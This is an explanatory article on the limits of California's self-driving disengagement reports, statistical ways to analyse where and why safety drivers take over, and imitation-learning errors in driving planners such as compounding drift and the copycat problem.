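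Companies also have discretion over what to report. The Robot Report observed of the 2023 reports that each company was "left to determine what a disengagement is". The written descriptions do little to make up for this. Ward combined all 6,584 reports for 2023 and found only 312 unique descriptions, or about one for every 21 reports, because each company tended to reuse its own templates.

Ward used software to group the descriptions and counted 1,926 disengagements, 29% of the total, in which an incorrect prediction led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. But so few phrases cover so many events that the number could largely reflect the stock wording of one or two companies with many disengagements. Another team, whose work Ward summarises, tried to turn the reports into simulated test scenarios and found that many lacked enough information to reconstruct what had happened.

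Finally, an annual rate combines results from different software versions. Suppose a fleet drives half its miles for the year with a version that disengages once every 10,000 miles, and the other half with a newer version that disengages once every 40,000. The annual figure is 16,000 miles per disengagement, less than half the newer version's figure.

Waymo's history shows these effects adding up. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a 2019 commentary on the previous year's reports, noted that Waymo's figure had improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reported a figure of 29,945 for the period ending in November 2020. Five years later it was 19,234, about a third lower, although Waymo had meanwhile opened a large driverless service.

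Waymo's published disengagement rate was worse in 2025 than in 2020, but it seems unlikely that its software drove worse. The rate probably worsened partly because Waymo had succeeded in moving its most reliable driving into commercial service, where the reporting rule did not apply. That would have left new vehicles, new software and unfamiliar streets as a larger share of the driving done by test cars with safety drivers.

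### Should companies publish the counts anyway?

Companies questioned the value of the data for years before California dropped the requirement, as Claims Journal (2020) noted. Their complaint is largely justified when outsiders use the figures to rank companies, since a company can improve its rank just by testing on easy roads.

But Claims Journal also pointed out that the reports, although selective, were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the public in the United States. There is still no common measure, and in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Axios says inconsistent reporting adds to the confusion and distrust around self-driving cars. Withdrawing a flawed public measure leaves people to compare companies using whatever figures the companies choose to release.

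The stronger case for publishing disengagement counts is that they let readers compare a company with its own past record. Nuro's rate tripled, which is too large an increase for chance to explain, and regulators and journalists can ask the company specifically about it. Without the counts, few people outside Nuro would have known about the increase. A statewide rate could not replace company counts because the mix of companies changes too much. Within two years, California's test mileage fell from over 9 million to 4.5 million and then doubled, and in the middle year 20 permit holders did no road testing.

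Publishing the counts with the software version, the company's instructions to its safety drivers and mileage by type of road would have answered many of the objections, because analysts could have compared like with like much more often. California's 2026 rules add monthly mileage for each vehicle but no longer pair it with disengagements.

### Do disengagements predict crashes?

Crashes and disengagements both accumulate with distance. A company that drives ten times as far as another will tend to have about ten times as many of each, so the two counts will rise together even if neither helps to predict the other. Distance alone would explain why a study of California's reports from September 2014 to November 2015 found, according to Ward, a strong correlation between autonomous miles and accidents.

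A later study in Ward's review, covering reports up to January 2017, found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Using this ratio to forecast accidents would be a mistake. Applied to 2025 disengagements, it would predict 1.4 accidents for Nuro and 1.0 for Waymo, even though Waymo's test cars drove 21 times as far.

A proper test has to compare rates. One way is to fit a model such as

$$\log \mathbb{E}[C_i] = \log E_i + \alpha + \beta r_i$$

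where $C_i$ is the number of crashes that company $i$ had in a given period, $E_i$ is its mileage and $r_i$ is its disengagement rate. The mileage term removes the effect of simply driving further. If $\beta$ is clearly above zero, companies with more disengagements per mile also crash more per mile. If it is close to zero, the disengagement rate adds nothing. Ward reports no result of this kind from the earlier studies he reviews, so they leave open whether disengagements predict crashes once mileage is taken into account.

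Even a well-estimated $\beta$ would be hard to interpret, because takeovers prevent crashes. A fleet with cautious safety drivers might have more disengagements and fewer collisions than one with complacent drivers, which would push $\beta$ down and could hide a real connection between poor planning and danger. Correcting for this would require estimating what would have happened without each takeover, using detailed logs that the public reports never included.

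Whether a disengagement rate predicts crashes would also depend on what counts as a crash. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged. It estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to have reported them to the police. A disengagement rate might predict minor scrapes at low speed but be a poor predictor of injuries.

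Over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's driverless service had 94% fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes than human drivers, according to peer-reviewed company research reported by Axios. An independent IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities. Judged only by the disengagement reports, Waymo would have seemed less reliable than in 2020 and about three times worse than Zoox. The crash record compares Waymo with people, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with Zoox, but it is far better evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are than the disengagement reports. It covers the service the public uses, over about 66 times the distance Waymo's test cars drove in California that year.

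### Injuries that the count can miss

A self-driving car can also hurt someone without disengaging. In 2026 TechCrunch examined injury reports that employers had filed with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that Waymo and Zoox test vehicles accounted for more than 20 injuries, including sprains, back pain and whiplash. Many involved hard braking or quick changes of direction.

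BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, a contractor whose staff test Waymo's cars, recorded 11 injuries across three cities for 2025, and that harsh braking was the main cause. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, sometimes for road debris that did not exist.

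If the car brakes violently but stays in self-driving mode, there is no disengagement to report, even if the driver gets whiplash. But some Zoox vehicles stopped suddenly in what BGR calls a "nogo" event, a complete shutdown of the autonomous system in response to an internal problem. Such a shutdown ends self-driving mode, so it probably should have appeared in the totals under California's former rule, though it would have counted the same as any other disengagement.

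Sudden braking can also hurt people outside the car. Fortune (2024) reported that federal regulators opened an investigation after Zoox vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. A safety driver has little chance of preventing such a crash, because the motorcyclist may already have hit the car by the time the driver realises that the stop is unnecessary.

These injuries are worrying, but they don't provide a rate either. Gizmodo notes that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles, and that some happened in Waymo's depots rather than on the road. Zoox told TechCrunch that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles it had driven. Comparing injuries with mileage is right, but no one can check Zoox's claim unless it gives the number of injuries and the miles driven for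 the same vehicles and period.

It is also unclear whether the planner caused the injuries. A stop for debris that isn't there suggests perception reported a false object and the planner reacted reasonably to it. Braking much harder than a real hazard requires looks more like a planning fault. The disengagement count doesn't separate these cases and may not include either.

### A named learned planner on public roads

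Companies report disengagement rates without identifying the planner, and their totals combine planner errors with sensor faults, software crashes and takeovers by nervous drivers. Research papers, by contrast, name the planner and describe how it works.

In *Int2Planner*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested one such planner on city streets. Int2Planner is a neural network that predicts the movements of other road users and plans the car's own path at the same time. It takes up to 64 points, four metres apart, along the possible routes ahead and treats each as a short-term destination. It generates a path for each point and gives each path a confidence score. During the road tests, the highest-scoring path went to the car's control system.

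The network learned from more than 600,000 short recordings of expert human drivers, collected mainly in cities, with the same type of vehicle that the researchers later used for the road tests. Using the same type of vehicle probably made the tests easier than switching to a new one would have.

The cars drove autonomously for "hundreds of kilometers in urban areas", with operators on board and a remote monitoring system to prevent dangerous behaviour if the model failed. The paper gives no exact distance or number of interventions, so the operators might have taken over every few kilometres or never. The published examples show the planner handling several traffic situations sensibly, which is evidence that it can work on a real car in real traffic. But the researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how often the planner fails.

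Even 500 kilometres without a takeover would show very little about the true rate, which by the rule of three could still be as high as one takeover every 167 kilometres. Nuro's cars averaged about 1,040 kilometres per disengagement in 2025, the worst of the three companies in the table. A car with that rate would have a 62% chance of completing 500 kilometres without a disengagement. Int2Planner would need more than 3,000 kilometres without a takeover to show that it was probably no worse than Nuro's cars, and the comparison would still depend on the streets being similarly difficult.

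Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the path with the highest confidence isn't necessarily the best one, especially in complex traffic. In simulation, adding hand-written rules that check the chosen path for collisions and adjust it raised Int2Planner's score from 0.678 to 0.746 on a set of hard scenarios with reactive traffic. They don't mention any such correction in their description of the road tests. A log of takeovers, broken down by type of manoeuvre, would have shown whether the cars needed one and for which types of manoeuvre.

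## Why takeovers concentrate in dense traffic

A few junctions may account for most of the takeovers in a city. There are three main explanations: the cars may pass through those junctions more often, the driving there may be harder, or the safety drivers may take over sooner.

The right response depends on the explanation. If the planner fails at a hard junction, engineers need to fix the planner. A cluster of takeovers outside the depot may only reflect the number of trips that begin there. If nervous drivers cause the cluster, the company may be wise to change nothing, because an unnecessary takeover does much less harm than a late one.

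If takeovers cluster in a place only because the cars drive there more often, the rate of takeovers per pass will be ordinary. To find out whether drivers took over sooner there, engineers need to know who was driving, what instructions that person had, and how much time remained before a possible collision. If the driving is harder there, the rate per pass should stay high whoever is at the wheel, and more passes should end in a collision when engineers simulate what would have happened without the takeover.

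### A 12 km loop, place by place

Suppose a test car drives a 12 km loop 500 times and its safety drivers take control 30 times. The loop includes an unprotected left turn, where the car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, and a street where vans stop to unload. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any route.

| Part of the loop | Length | Distance over 500 laps | Takeovers | Distance per takeover |
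|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected left turn | 0.1 km | 50 km | 18 | 2.8 km |
| Loading street | 0.6 km | 300 km | 6 | 50 km |
| Everything else | 11.3 km | 5,650 km | 6 | 942 km |
| Whole loop | 12 km | 6,000 km | 30 | 200 km |

Takeovers averaged one per 200 km over the loop, but the rate was much higher at the left turn and lower elsewhere. The turn makes up 0.8% of the distance and 60% of the takeovers. If takeovers depended only on distance, the turn would have had about 0.25 of them rather than 18. The car makes the turn only once per lap, so more driving there can't explain the difference.

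If the company reroutes the car to skip the turn, and the detour adds no distance or takeovers, 12 takeovers remain over 5,950 km. The average distance between takeovers rises to about 496 km, two and a half times the old figure, even though the planner is unchanged.

How much more frequent takeovers are at the turn depends on whether they are measured by distance or by time. Per kilometre, they are about 180 times as frequent there as on the rest of the loop. The hourly ratio is lower because the car spends a long time at the junction for the short distance it covers. If a lap takes 36 minutes and the turn takes 40 seconds of it, takeovers are about 80 times as frequent per hour. For a single manoeuvre, the clearest measure is probably the rate per attempt, which here is 18 in 500, or 3.6%.

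Splitting the loop also leaves fewer events in each part. The loading street had only six takeovers, so the Poisson interval for its takeover rate runs from one per 23 km to one per 136 km.

### Why crowding makes planning harder

A van approaching the junction might keep its speed, brake or turn. If each nearby road user has three plausible moves, the number of combinations for $n$ road users is

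$$N = 3^n$$

If each road user has three possible futures, four road users have 81 joint futures and twelve have 531,441. Tripling the number of road users therefore multiplies the number of joint futures by more than 6,000.

A planner doesn't have to examine every combination of moves that road users could make. A cyclist riding away from the junction hardly matters, and when a van stops, the cars queuing behind it stop too. The number of combinations is therefore an upper limit on the difficulty. But the planner still has to work out which moves matter and which go together, and a forecast that gives each road user's probabilities separately doesn't contain that information.

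Forecasting errors also become more likely as the number of road users grows. If the software predicts each road user correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all of them correctly 81% of the time when there are four and 54% of the time when there are twelve. Many of those errors will be harmless, but at a crowded junction more of them involve someone close to the car's path.

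Learned planners face a related problem with training data. Even Int2Planner's 600,000-plus recordings would provide little more than one example for each joint future of twelve road users at a single junction. A model doesn't need an example of every joint future, because it can generalise from similar situations. But in a crowded scene it has to generalise more, and it can go wrong in more ways when it does.

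Planning is also harder because the car's own movement changes what other people do. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested planners in a simulated left turn where oncoming vehicles might yield or keep their speed. One comparison planner could not determine which they would do and became deadlocked.

Left turns combine many of these demands. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) classifies 21 driving behaviours and gives the unprotected left turn the highest total safety load. The car needs a gap in oncoming traffic and a clear pedestrian crossing. It must also stay stable through the curve, obey the signal, and settle who goes first with vehicles turning left from the opposite side. The ranking is based on what the manoeuvre requires, so it supports the expectation that left turns are hard but doesn't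 measure how often planners fail at them.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 91 left-turn cases, three times each. Autoware collided in 7 of the 273 runs (2.6%), all of which began with a time to collision of about 1.1 seconds or less, so it had little time to respond. The assessment rated 92% of the other 266 runs "ultra-conservative", based on the smallest time to collision in each run, adjusted for the starting conditions. A safety driver might therefore take over from the same system at the same junction either because it was about to hit something or because it was being much too careful. Testing a fixed number of runs also gives a rate per attempt, which public disengagement reports don't provide.

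### When safety drivers take over sooner

Drivers started 89% of California's reported disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Drivers usually take over when in doubt, and they have more reason for doubt at a crowded junction, so takeovers would cluster there to some extent even if the planner drove equally well everywhere.

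Other people can also prompt a takeover. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, who sometimes switched the system off because they sensed discomfort or anger in passengers and other road users, or felt embarrassed by the car's behavior. Hesitation is more likely to bother others at a busy junction, where people may be queuing behind the car, than on an empty road. The interviewees were owners rather than trained safety drivers, and 91% were men, so the interviews can't show how common such takeovers are in test fleets.

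Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to measure the role of trust using California's earliest reports. The monthly rate of takeovers started by drivers had a correlation of 0.73 with the rate of disengagements started by the system. They concluded that drivers who had seen the system fail trusted it less and took over more readily.

That is plausible, but a month of difficult streets would raise both rates without any change in trust. The data also came from only two companies, Google and Mercedes-Benz, whose overall disengagement rates differed by a factor of almost 900. Combining data from companies with such different rates can produce a strong correlation even if the two rates are unrelated within each company.

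Counterfactual simulation can help show whether a takeover prevented a collision. Dixit and colleagues report that Google replayed its 69 driver-initiated disengagements in simulation and found that 13 would have ended in a collision. Google considered the other 56 safety-critical for reasons such as failing to yield or misreading a traffic light. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) also included the disengagements that would have led to contact in simulation. Neither set of results, as reported, gives a simulated collision rate for each junction. If a company published these rates, readers could see whether the takeovers in a cluster mostly prevented collisions or were mostly precautionary.

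Another approach is to compare takeovers with similar moments when nobody took over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. For part of their analysis, they compared occasions when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead before a takeover with occasions from the same drives, at similar starting speeds, when the system stayed on.

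The researchers measured danger by looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car closing at 5 metres per second from 20 metres away has a looming value of 0.25 per second and would hit the vehicle ahead in four seconds at that speed. They fitted a model to how people braked after a takeover, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting point. Takeovers were more likely when the assisted car's looming exceeded the simulated human's.

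This suggests that drivers were responding at least partly to what the car was doing, not just to their own nerves. However, people who have just taken over may drive more carefully than usual, so the model could make ordinary assisted driving look too bold. Wang and Zhou also excluded turns, planned lane changes and stops at lights from their main set of reviewed takeovers, so their results provide little evidence about left turns.

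The same study helps explain why early takeovers make sense in tight traffic. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Because the danger often grows after the driver takes control, a driver who waits to be sure a takeover is needed may leave too little room to brake.

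A test team could compare drivers fairly by rotating them between routes and recording the time to collision when each driver first touches a control. Recording it at disengagement would be too late. Wang and Zhou found that drivers began acting before the system disengaged in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a study in Las Vegas, limited the influence of cautious takeovers by counting only the 183 disengagements in which the safety driver was right to correct the remote driver. It recorded one such disengagement per 78 km over 14,292 km of driving and mapped where the cars drove. The rate doesn't measure planner performance because the faults were human, but a company could apply the same method to planners.

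### Testing whether takeovers cluster

A simple test for clustering is to divide the loop into equal pieces, count the takeovers in each, and compare the variance of the counts with their mean:

$$D = \frac{s^2}{\bar{k}}$$

Here $\bar{k}$ is the mean count and $s^2$ is the variance. If takeovers occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, $D$ should be close to 1. The loop has 120 pieces of 100 metres, with an average of 0.25 takeovers each. If the turn occupies one piece and the other 12 takeovers fall in 12 different pieces, the variance is 2.76 and $D$ is about 11, which is strong evidence of clustering.

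But the test can miss a cluster. Without the turn, $D$ drops to 0.9, which suggests no clustering remains, even though takeovers are 19 times as frequent per kilometre in the loading street as on ordinary roads. The formula doesn't include the positions of the pieces, so six adjacent pieces with one takeover each give the same $D$ as six scattered across the city. If the pieces are 600 metres long and one covers exactly the loading street, $D$ is about 3 without the turn, provided the other six takeovers still fall in separate pieces. Analysts should therefore test several piece lengths.

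A negative binomial model allows for the extra variation and can also test possible causes:

$$\log \mu_i = \log E_i + \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(k_i) = \mu_i + \alpha \mu_i^2$$

For road segment $i$, $k_i$ is the number of takeovers, $\mu_i$ is the expected number, $E_i$ is the number of passes, and $x_i$ is a measure of crowding, such as the average number of road users within 30 metres. The term $\alpha$ captures variation that crowding and exposure don't explain. When $\alpha$ is zero, the model reduces to a Poisson model.

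If $\beta_1$ is 0.1, each additional road user raises the takeover rate per pass by about 10%, and eight more road users make it 2.2 times as high. Adding a term for each safety driver would show whether crowding still affected the takeover rate when the same people were driving. This wouldn't entirely settle the question, because the same driver may be more cautious in crowds than on quiet roads.

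A density map shows the clusters. The usual method, kernel density estimation, spreads each event over a small surrounding area and adds up the results. *Identifying High-Risk Areas for Traffic Collisions in Montgomery, Maryland* (2025) used it for ordinary crashes and found, "as expected", that they were concentrated in densely populated areas. A map of crash counts can't show whether those roads are dangerous or just busy.

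*Traffic Collisions* (2026) identified crash hotspots in Dubai at confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, and suggested high traffic volumes as one cause. A significance test can show that a cluster is unlikely to be chance, but the cluster may still exist because more traffic passes through that area.

To account for exposure, analysts can smooth the distance driven in the same way as the takeovers and divide one map by the other:

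$$\hat{r}(s) = \frac{\sum_i K(s-s_i)}{\sum_j \ell_j\,K(s-u_j)}$$

The numerator adds up takeovers at locations $s_i$, and the denominator adds up short stretches of driving of length $\ell_j$ at locations $u_j$. The function $K$ gives nearby points more weight. The denominator is close to zero where the cars have hardly driven, so one takeover there can create a false peak. The map should leave those areas blank.

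Researchers can also map exposure within a junction. *SinD 2.0* (2026) divided six signal-controlled intersections in Chinese cities into one-metre-square cells and added up the time vehicles spent in each. In Changchun the time was concentrated in a small area, while in Xi'an it was spread across a wide central area that pedestrians and cyclists also crossed. Time in a cell is an imperfect measure of exposure for planners, because a stationary queue adds a lot of time but requires few decisions.

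Crowding alone may be a poor predictor of takeovers. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026) mapped traffic conflicts at three camera sites in New York and found that they peaked around particular kinds of interaction, not simply in the busiest areas. Along the main vehicle routes, for example, most conflicts arose from merging and following. If the same is true of takeovers, a street with eight road users whose paths cross will be harder for a planner than one with twenty cars moving in line.

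### Takeovers that come in bursts

Suppose a lorry blocks a loading street. The safety driver takes over, switches self-driving mode back on too early, and has to take over twice more before the car gets past. The log records three takeovers, all caused by the same lorry. Treating them as independent overstates the evidence that the street is difficult.

Software releases can cause longer bursts of takeovers. If 12 of the 18 takeovers at the left turn happened during 50 laps with a faulty release, the rate would be 24% per attempt with that release and 1.3% over the other 450 laps. Engineers who looked only at the map might spend weeks studying the junction when they should be comparing the two releases.

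Bursts also make a count less informative. A count of thirty independent takeovers has a relative standard error of about 18%. If the takeovers came in ten bursts of three, each with a single cause, only ten events are independent, and the error is about 32%.

The ratio $D$ and the negative binomial model alone can't show why the variance is high, because places that differ in difficulty can produce the same counts as takeovers that trigger one another. The times of the takeovers help distinguish these explanations. If a junction is always hard, its takeovers should be spread over many days, drivers and software versions.

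Several studies deal with part of this problem. Wang and Zhou merged periods of self-driving separated by less than a second and filtered out repeated switching, so that a flickering signal didn't count as many takeovers. Their data still average more than six takeovers per drive and 45 per driver. They sensibly tested their braking model on drivers they had not used to fit it. In the Autoware tests, two of the 91 cases caused two collisions each, so the seven collisions came from only five cases.

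*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used the date of each California disengagement and the monthly mileage of each vehicle over two years. Data like these can show the months in which a car's disengagement rate jumped, but not how many miles it drove on a particular street.

A test team with full logs can also merge takeovers that occur close together in time and place, then add terms to the model for each day and software release. It should keep the original records too, because three failed attempts to pass a lorry are worse than one, and merging would count them as a single takeover.

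### Streets and freeways

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) predicted fewer disengagements per mile on controlled-access highways than on crowded urban streets. That seems reasonable, since freeways have no crossing cyclists or oncoming left turns. But the paper also noted that California's data don't record which types of road the cars drove on.

Other studies count where disengagements happened, and their results vary widely. The largest, *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025), covers about 39,000 California reports, nearly all from 2019 to 2022.

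| Study | Events | Share on streets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | 652 system failures with reaction times, 2014–2015 | 98% | Only Google and Mercedes-Benz |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 39,273 disengagements, mainly 2019–2022 | 82% | Three companies filed 61% of the reports |
| Khan and colleagues | 8,216 disengagements, 2022 | About 60% | The location breakdown omits 1,653 reports |
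| Khan and colleagues | 6,562 disengagements, 2023 | 24% | Apple filed about half of the reports |

The fall in the share of reports from streets, from 60% to 24% in one year, probably reflects changes in who was testing where more than changes in city driving. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The 60% figure is also uncertain because it uses only reports that list a location. If none of the others happened on streets, the share would be 48%.

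These figures are shares of disengagements, not rates per mile. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, the reports include the location of disengagements but give autonomous miles as a total for each permit holder. Kohanpour and colleagues leave the mileage column in their results blank for every type of road.

The missing mileage data could reverse the conclusion. Suppose 82% of disengagements happen on streets and 18% on highways. If the cars drove half their miles on streets, the disengagement rate per mile there would be about 4.5 times the highway rate. If they drove 95% of their miles on streets, it would be about a quarter of the highway rate.

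*Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) adds road-network and land-use data to the state's records. The added data describe the streets that exist, but they don't show how many miles test cars drove on them.

The best-known claim that city streets are easier comes from Ward's 2024 review. Ward reports that automated vehicles were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, and takes this to suggest that complex urban driving presents fewer unforeseen challenges. *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) is the source of this finding, but the researchers used their model to answer a different question.

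Boggs and colleagues began with disengagements that had already happened and modelled whether the system or the human had started each one. According to their abstract, the system was less likely to be the one that started it on streets than on freeways. The result is a probability given a disengagement,

$$P(\text{system started it} \mid \text{disengagement},\ \text{road type})$$

rather than the number of disengagements per mile.

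Suppose cars drive 1,000 miles on streets and 1,000 miles on freeways. On streets there are 40 disengagements, and the system starts 8 of them, or 20%. On freeways there are 10, and the system starts 4, or 40%. The system starts half as large a share of the disengagements on streets, but it starts twice as many there, and the total is four times as high.

Even the direction of the finding is uncertain, because the highlights published with the abstract state the opposite, that system-initiated disengagements are more likely on streets. The analysis also covered only 5,731 of the 159,840 reported disengagements. According to Khan and colleagues, the researchers excluded about 147,000 reports from two companies because every human-initiated disengagement had the same description, "operator takeover".

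If the abstract is right, early takeovers could easily explain the result. On a busy street, a safety driver may take over before the system detects a problem, so the system has fewer chances to start the disengagement itself. The study therefore doesn't confirm that takeovers cluster in cities, but it gives no good reason to doubt it.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviewed earlier research that identified intersections as hotspots for automated-vehicle crashes, about 60% of which were rear-end collisions. These studies are useful evidence that takeovers cluster in cities, but they cover crashes rather than takeovers, and calculating a crash rate at intersections would also require the number of intersections crossed.

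In the left-turn conflicts that Khan and colleagues identified from the few detailed narratives in California's 2022 reports, the automated car was going straight with the right of way and another vehicle turned into or across its path. A cluster of takeovers at a left-turn junction may therefore include some from cars that weren't turning. Recording the manoeuvre as well as the place would separate these cases.

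Harder driving probably explains a good part of any cluster of takeovers in dense traffic, but California's reports can't show how much. The coordinates that companies must now report won't be enough to work this out, because outsiders still won't know how often the cars passed each place.

A fixed route avoids much of this problem because the operator knows which roads the vehicle takes on every trip. In *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (2025), Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha studied an automated shuttle on a 2.2-mile route at a North Carolina university. The shuttle's operator logged the coordinates and cause of each disengagement. The effect of disengagements on speed varied considerably between segments of the route. The researchers thought this probably reflected differences in traffic, road layout and traffic control.

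The operator had programmed the shuttle to make only right turns at intersections. At one signal, where the direct route required a left turn, it turned right into a car park and then right again onto the main road, so the log contains no evidence of how it would have handled the left turn.

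## Planner errors that come from learning by imitation

Some of the faults that planners show in dense traffic come from learning by imitation. The planner imitates an expert, which may be a person or, in a simulator, a program that is given the exact position of every road user. The evidence on these errors comes from research planners, nearly all of which drove in simulation.

### What an imitating planner tries to match

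Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the training objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the car sensed at recorded moment $i$, $c_i$ is a navigation command such as "turn left", and $a_i$ is what the expert did. The planner $\pi$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the gap between its action and the expert's. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the total gap.

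Every recorded moment has the same weight in this sum, whether the car was cruising along an empty street or braking for a child. The sum also covers only situations the expert got into. A careful expert rarely has two wheels over the centre line, so the recordings contain little about how to return to the lane.

### How small errors compound

If a planner takes a left turn slightly wide, the car ends up where the expert driver seldom was. The planner's next action is then less reliable, and a second error can take the car even further from the training data.

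Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out limits on how much this can cost. Suppose the planner makes $T$ decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and differs from the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states along the expert's path. The expected number of mistakes along that path is $T\epsilon$, so the chance of having made at least one by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$. Now assume the worst, that every step from the first mistake onwards costs the full 1. Each of the $T$ steps then adds at most $T\epsilon$ to the expected cost, which gives

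$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive by the planner $\pi$ or the expert $\pi^*$.

The limit is lower if the expert also labels the states that the planner itself reaches, and the planner's error rate in those states is $\epsilon$. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. A drive contains about $T\epsilon$ wrong actions, and each adds at most $u$:

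$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The table uses ten decisions a second and one error per 1,000 decisions. It also uses $u = 5$, which means an expert could undo any mistake with half a second of bad driving.

| Length of drive | $T$ | Extra cost allowed by $T^2\epsilon$ | Extra cost allowed by $uT\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 40 | 1 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

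Both bounds limit the extra cost rather than predict it. After 100 seconds, the first allows an extra cost of 1,000, the maximum possible over 1,000 steps, so it rules nothing out. A real planner may correct a wide turn at the next step because it can see the road edge. The second bound also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, as a crash does, $u$ grows with $T$ and the advantage disappears.

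Errors can still build up almost this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each output becomes the next input. With the same error rate, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later inputs.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the planner drive while the expert records the right action for each state the planner reaches. Engineers add those labels to the training data, train again and repeat. Retraining on takeovers uses a similar idea. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo instead altered recorded expert drives to create collisions and departures from the road, and penalised those outcomes in training. They showed the resulting model driving a real car.

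To the driver, compounding error looks like a drift that the car corrects too late or not at all. The driver takes over after the errors have built up, so the car's last action before the takeover may not be the original mistake.

### Copying the last action

Some imitation errors come from shortcuts rather than drift. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the expert's action in recordings but isn't the reason for it. Researchers identified several between 2019 and 2023, mostly using small networks in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving.

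A planner that receives a single camera image can't tell how fast the vehicle ahead is moving, so engineers often supply the last few images too. Those images also reveal what the car itself has just done, and a planner can learn to repeat the expert's previous action instead of responding to the road. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) coined the term "copycat problem" for this error in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

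Their example is a car waiting at a red light. If a recording has 60 moments of braking followed by 40 of accelerating, a planner that always repeats the previous action matches the expert at every moment except the change, or about 99% of the time. On the road, though, it would keep braking and never set off. Their experiments used simulated robots rather than cars, but some of those robots also never started moving.

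*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) explains when training favours copying. If a copying planner has an error of 1 whenever the expert changes action and 0 otherwise, its average error equals the fraction of moments with a change, $\epsilon_{CP}$. Training prefers copying to good driving when

$$\text{error of the planner that drives best} > \epsilon_{CP}$$

If the expert changes action at 1% of moments, a planner that just copies the expert's previous action is wrong only at those moments. A planner that drives well but differs from a noisy expert by 0.02 on average will score worse on imitation error than the copying planner.

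In dense CARLA traffic, a planner given only the current image and the car's speed completed 42.7% of its drives, while one that also had past images completed 33.0%. Without the speed, the single-image planner completed 9.2% and the one with past images completed 25.7%. Past images therefore contain useful information, but they reduced performance when the planner already knew its speed. Drift alone is unlikely to explain this, because the training data already included disturbed driving meant to counter it. Giving extra weight to moments of unexpected change in the expert's action raised the completion rate of the planner with speed and past images from 33.0% to 43.4%.

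*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports a more direct test. The researchers took moments when the car was moving and the planner chose to continue, then replaced the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The planner stopped in 40.9% of cases, although nothing in the scene required it. A redesigned planner stopped in 16.2% of cases and completed 52.0 of 100 dense-traffic drives, compared with 34.1 for the original.

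In these CARLA tests, a safety driver would have seen one car stay stopped after a pedestrian had crossed and another keep accelerating towards slower traffic.

### Staying stopped after a stop

A planner can fail to restart after a stop even when it receives no past images, a failure researchers call the inertia problem. Codevilla and colleagues tested a planner that received one image and the car's speed. In recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the planner learned to link low speed with not accelerating.

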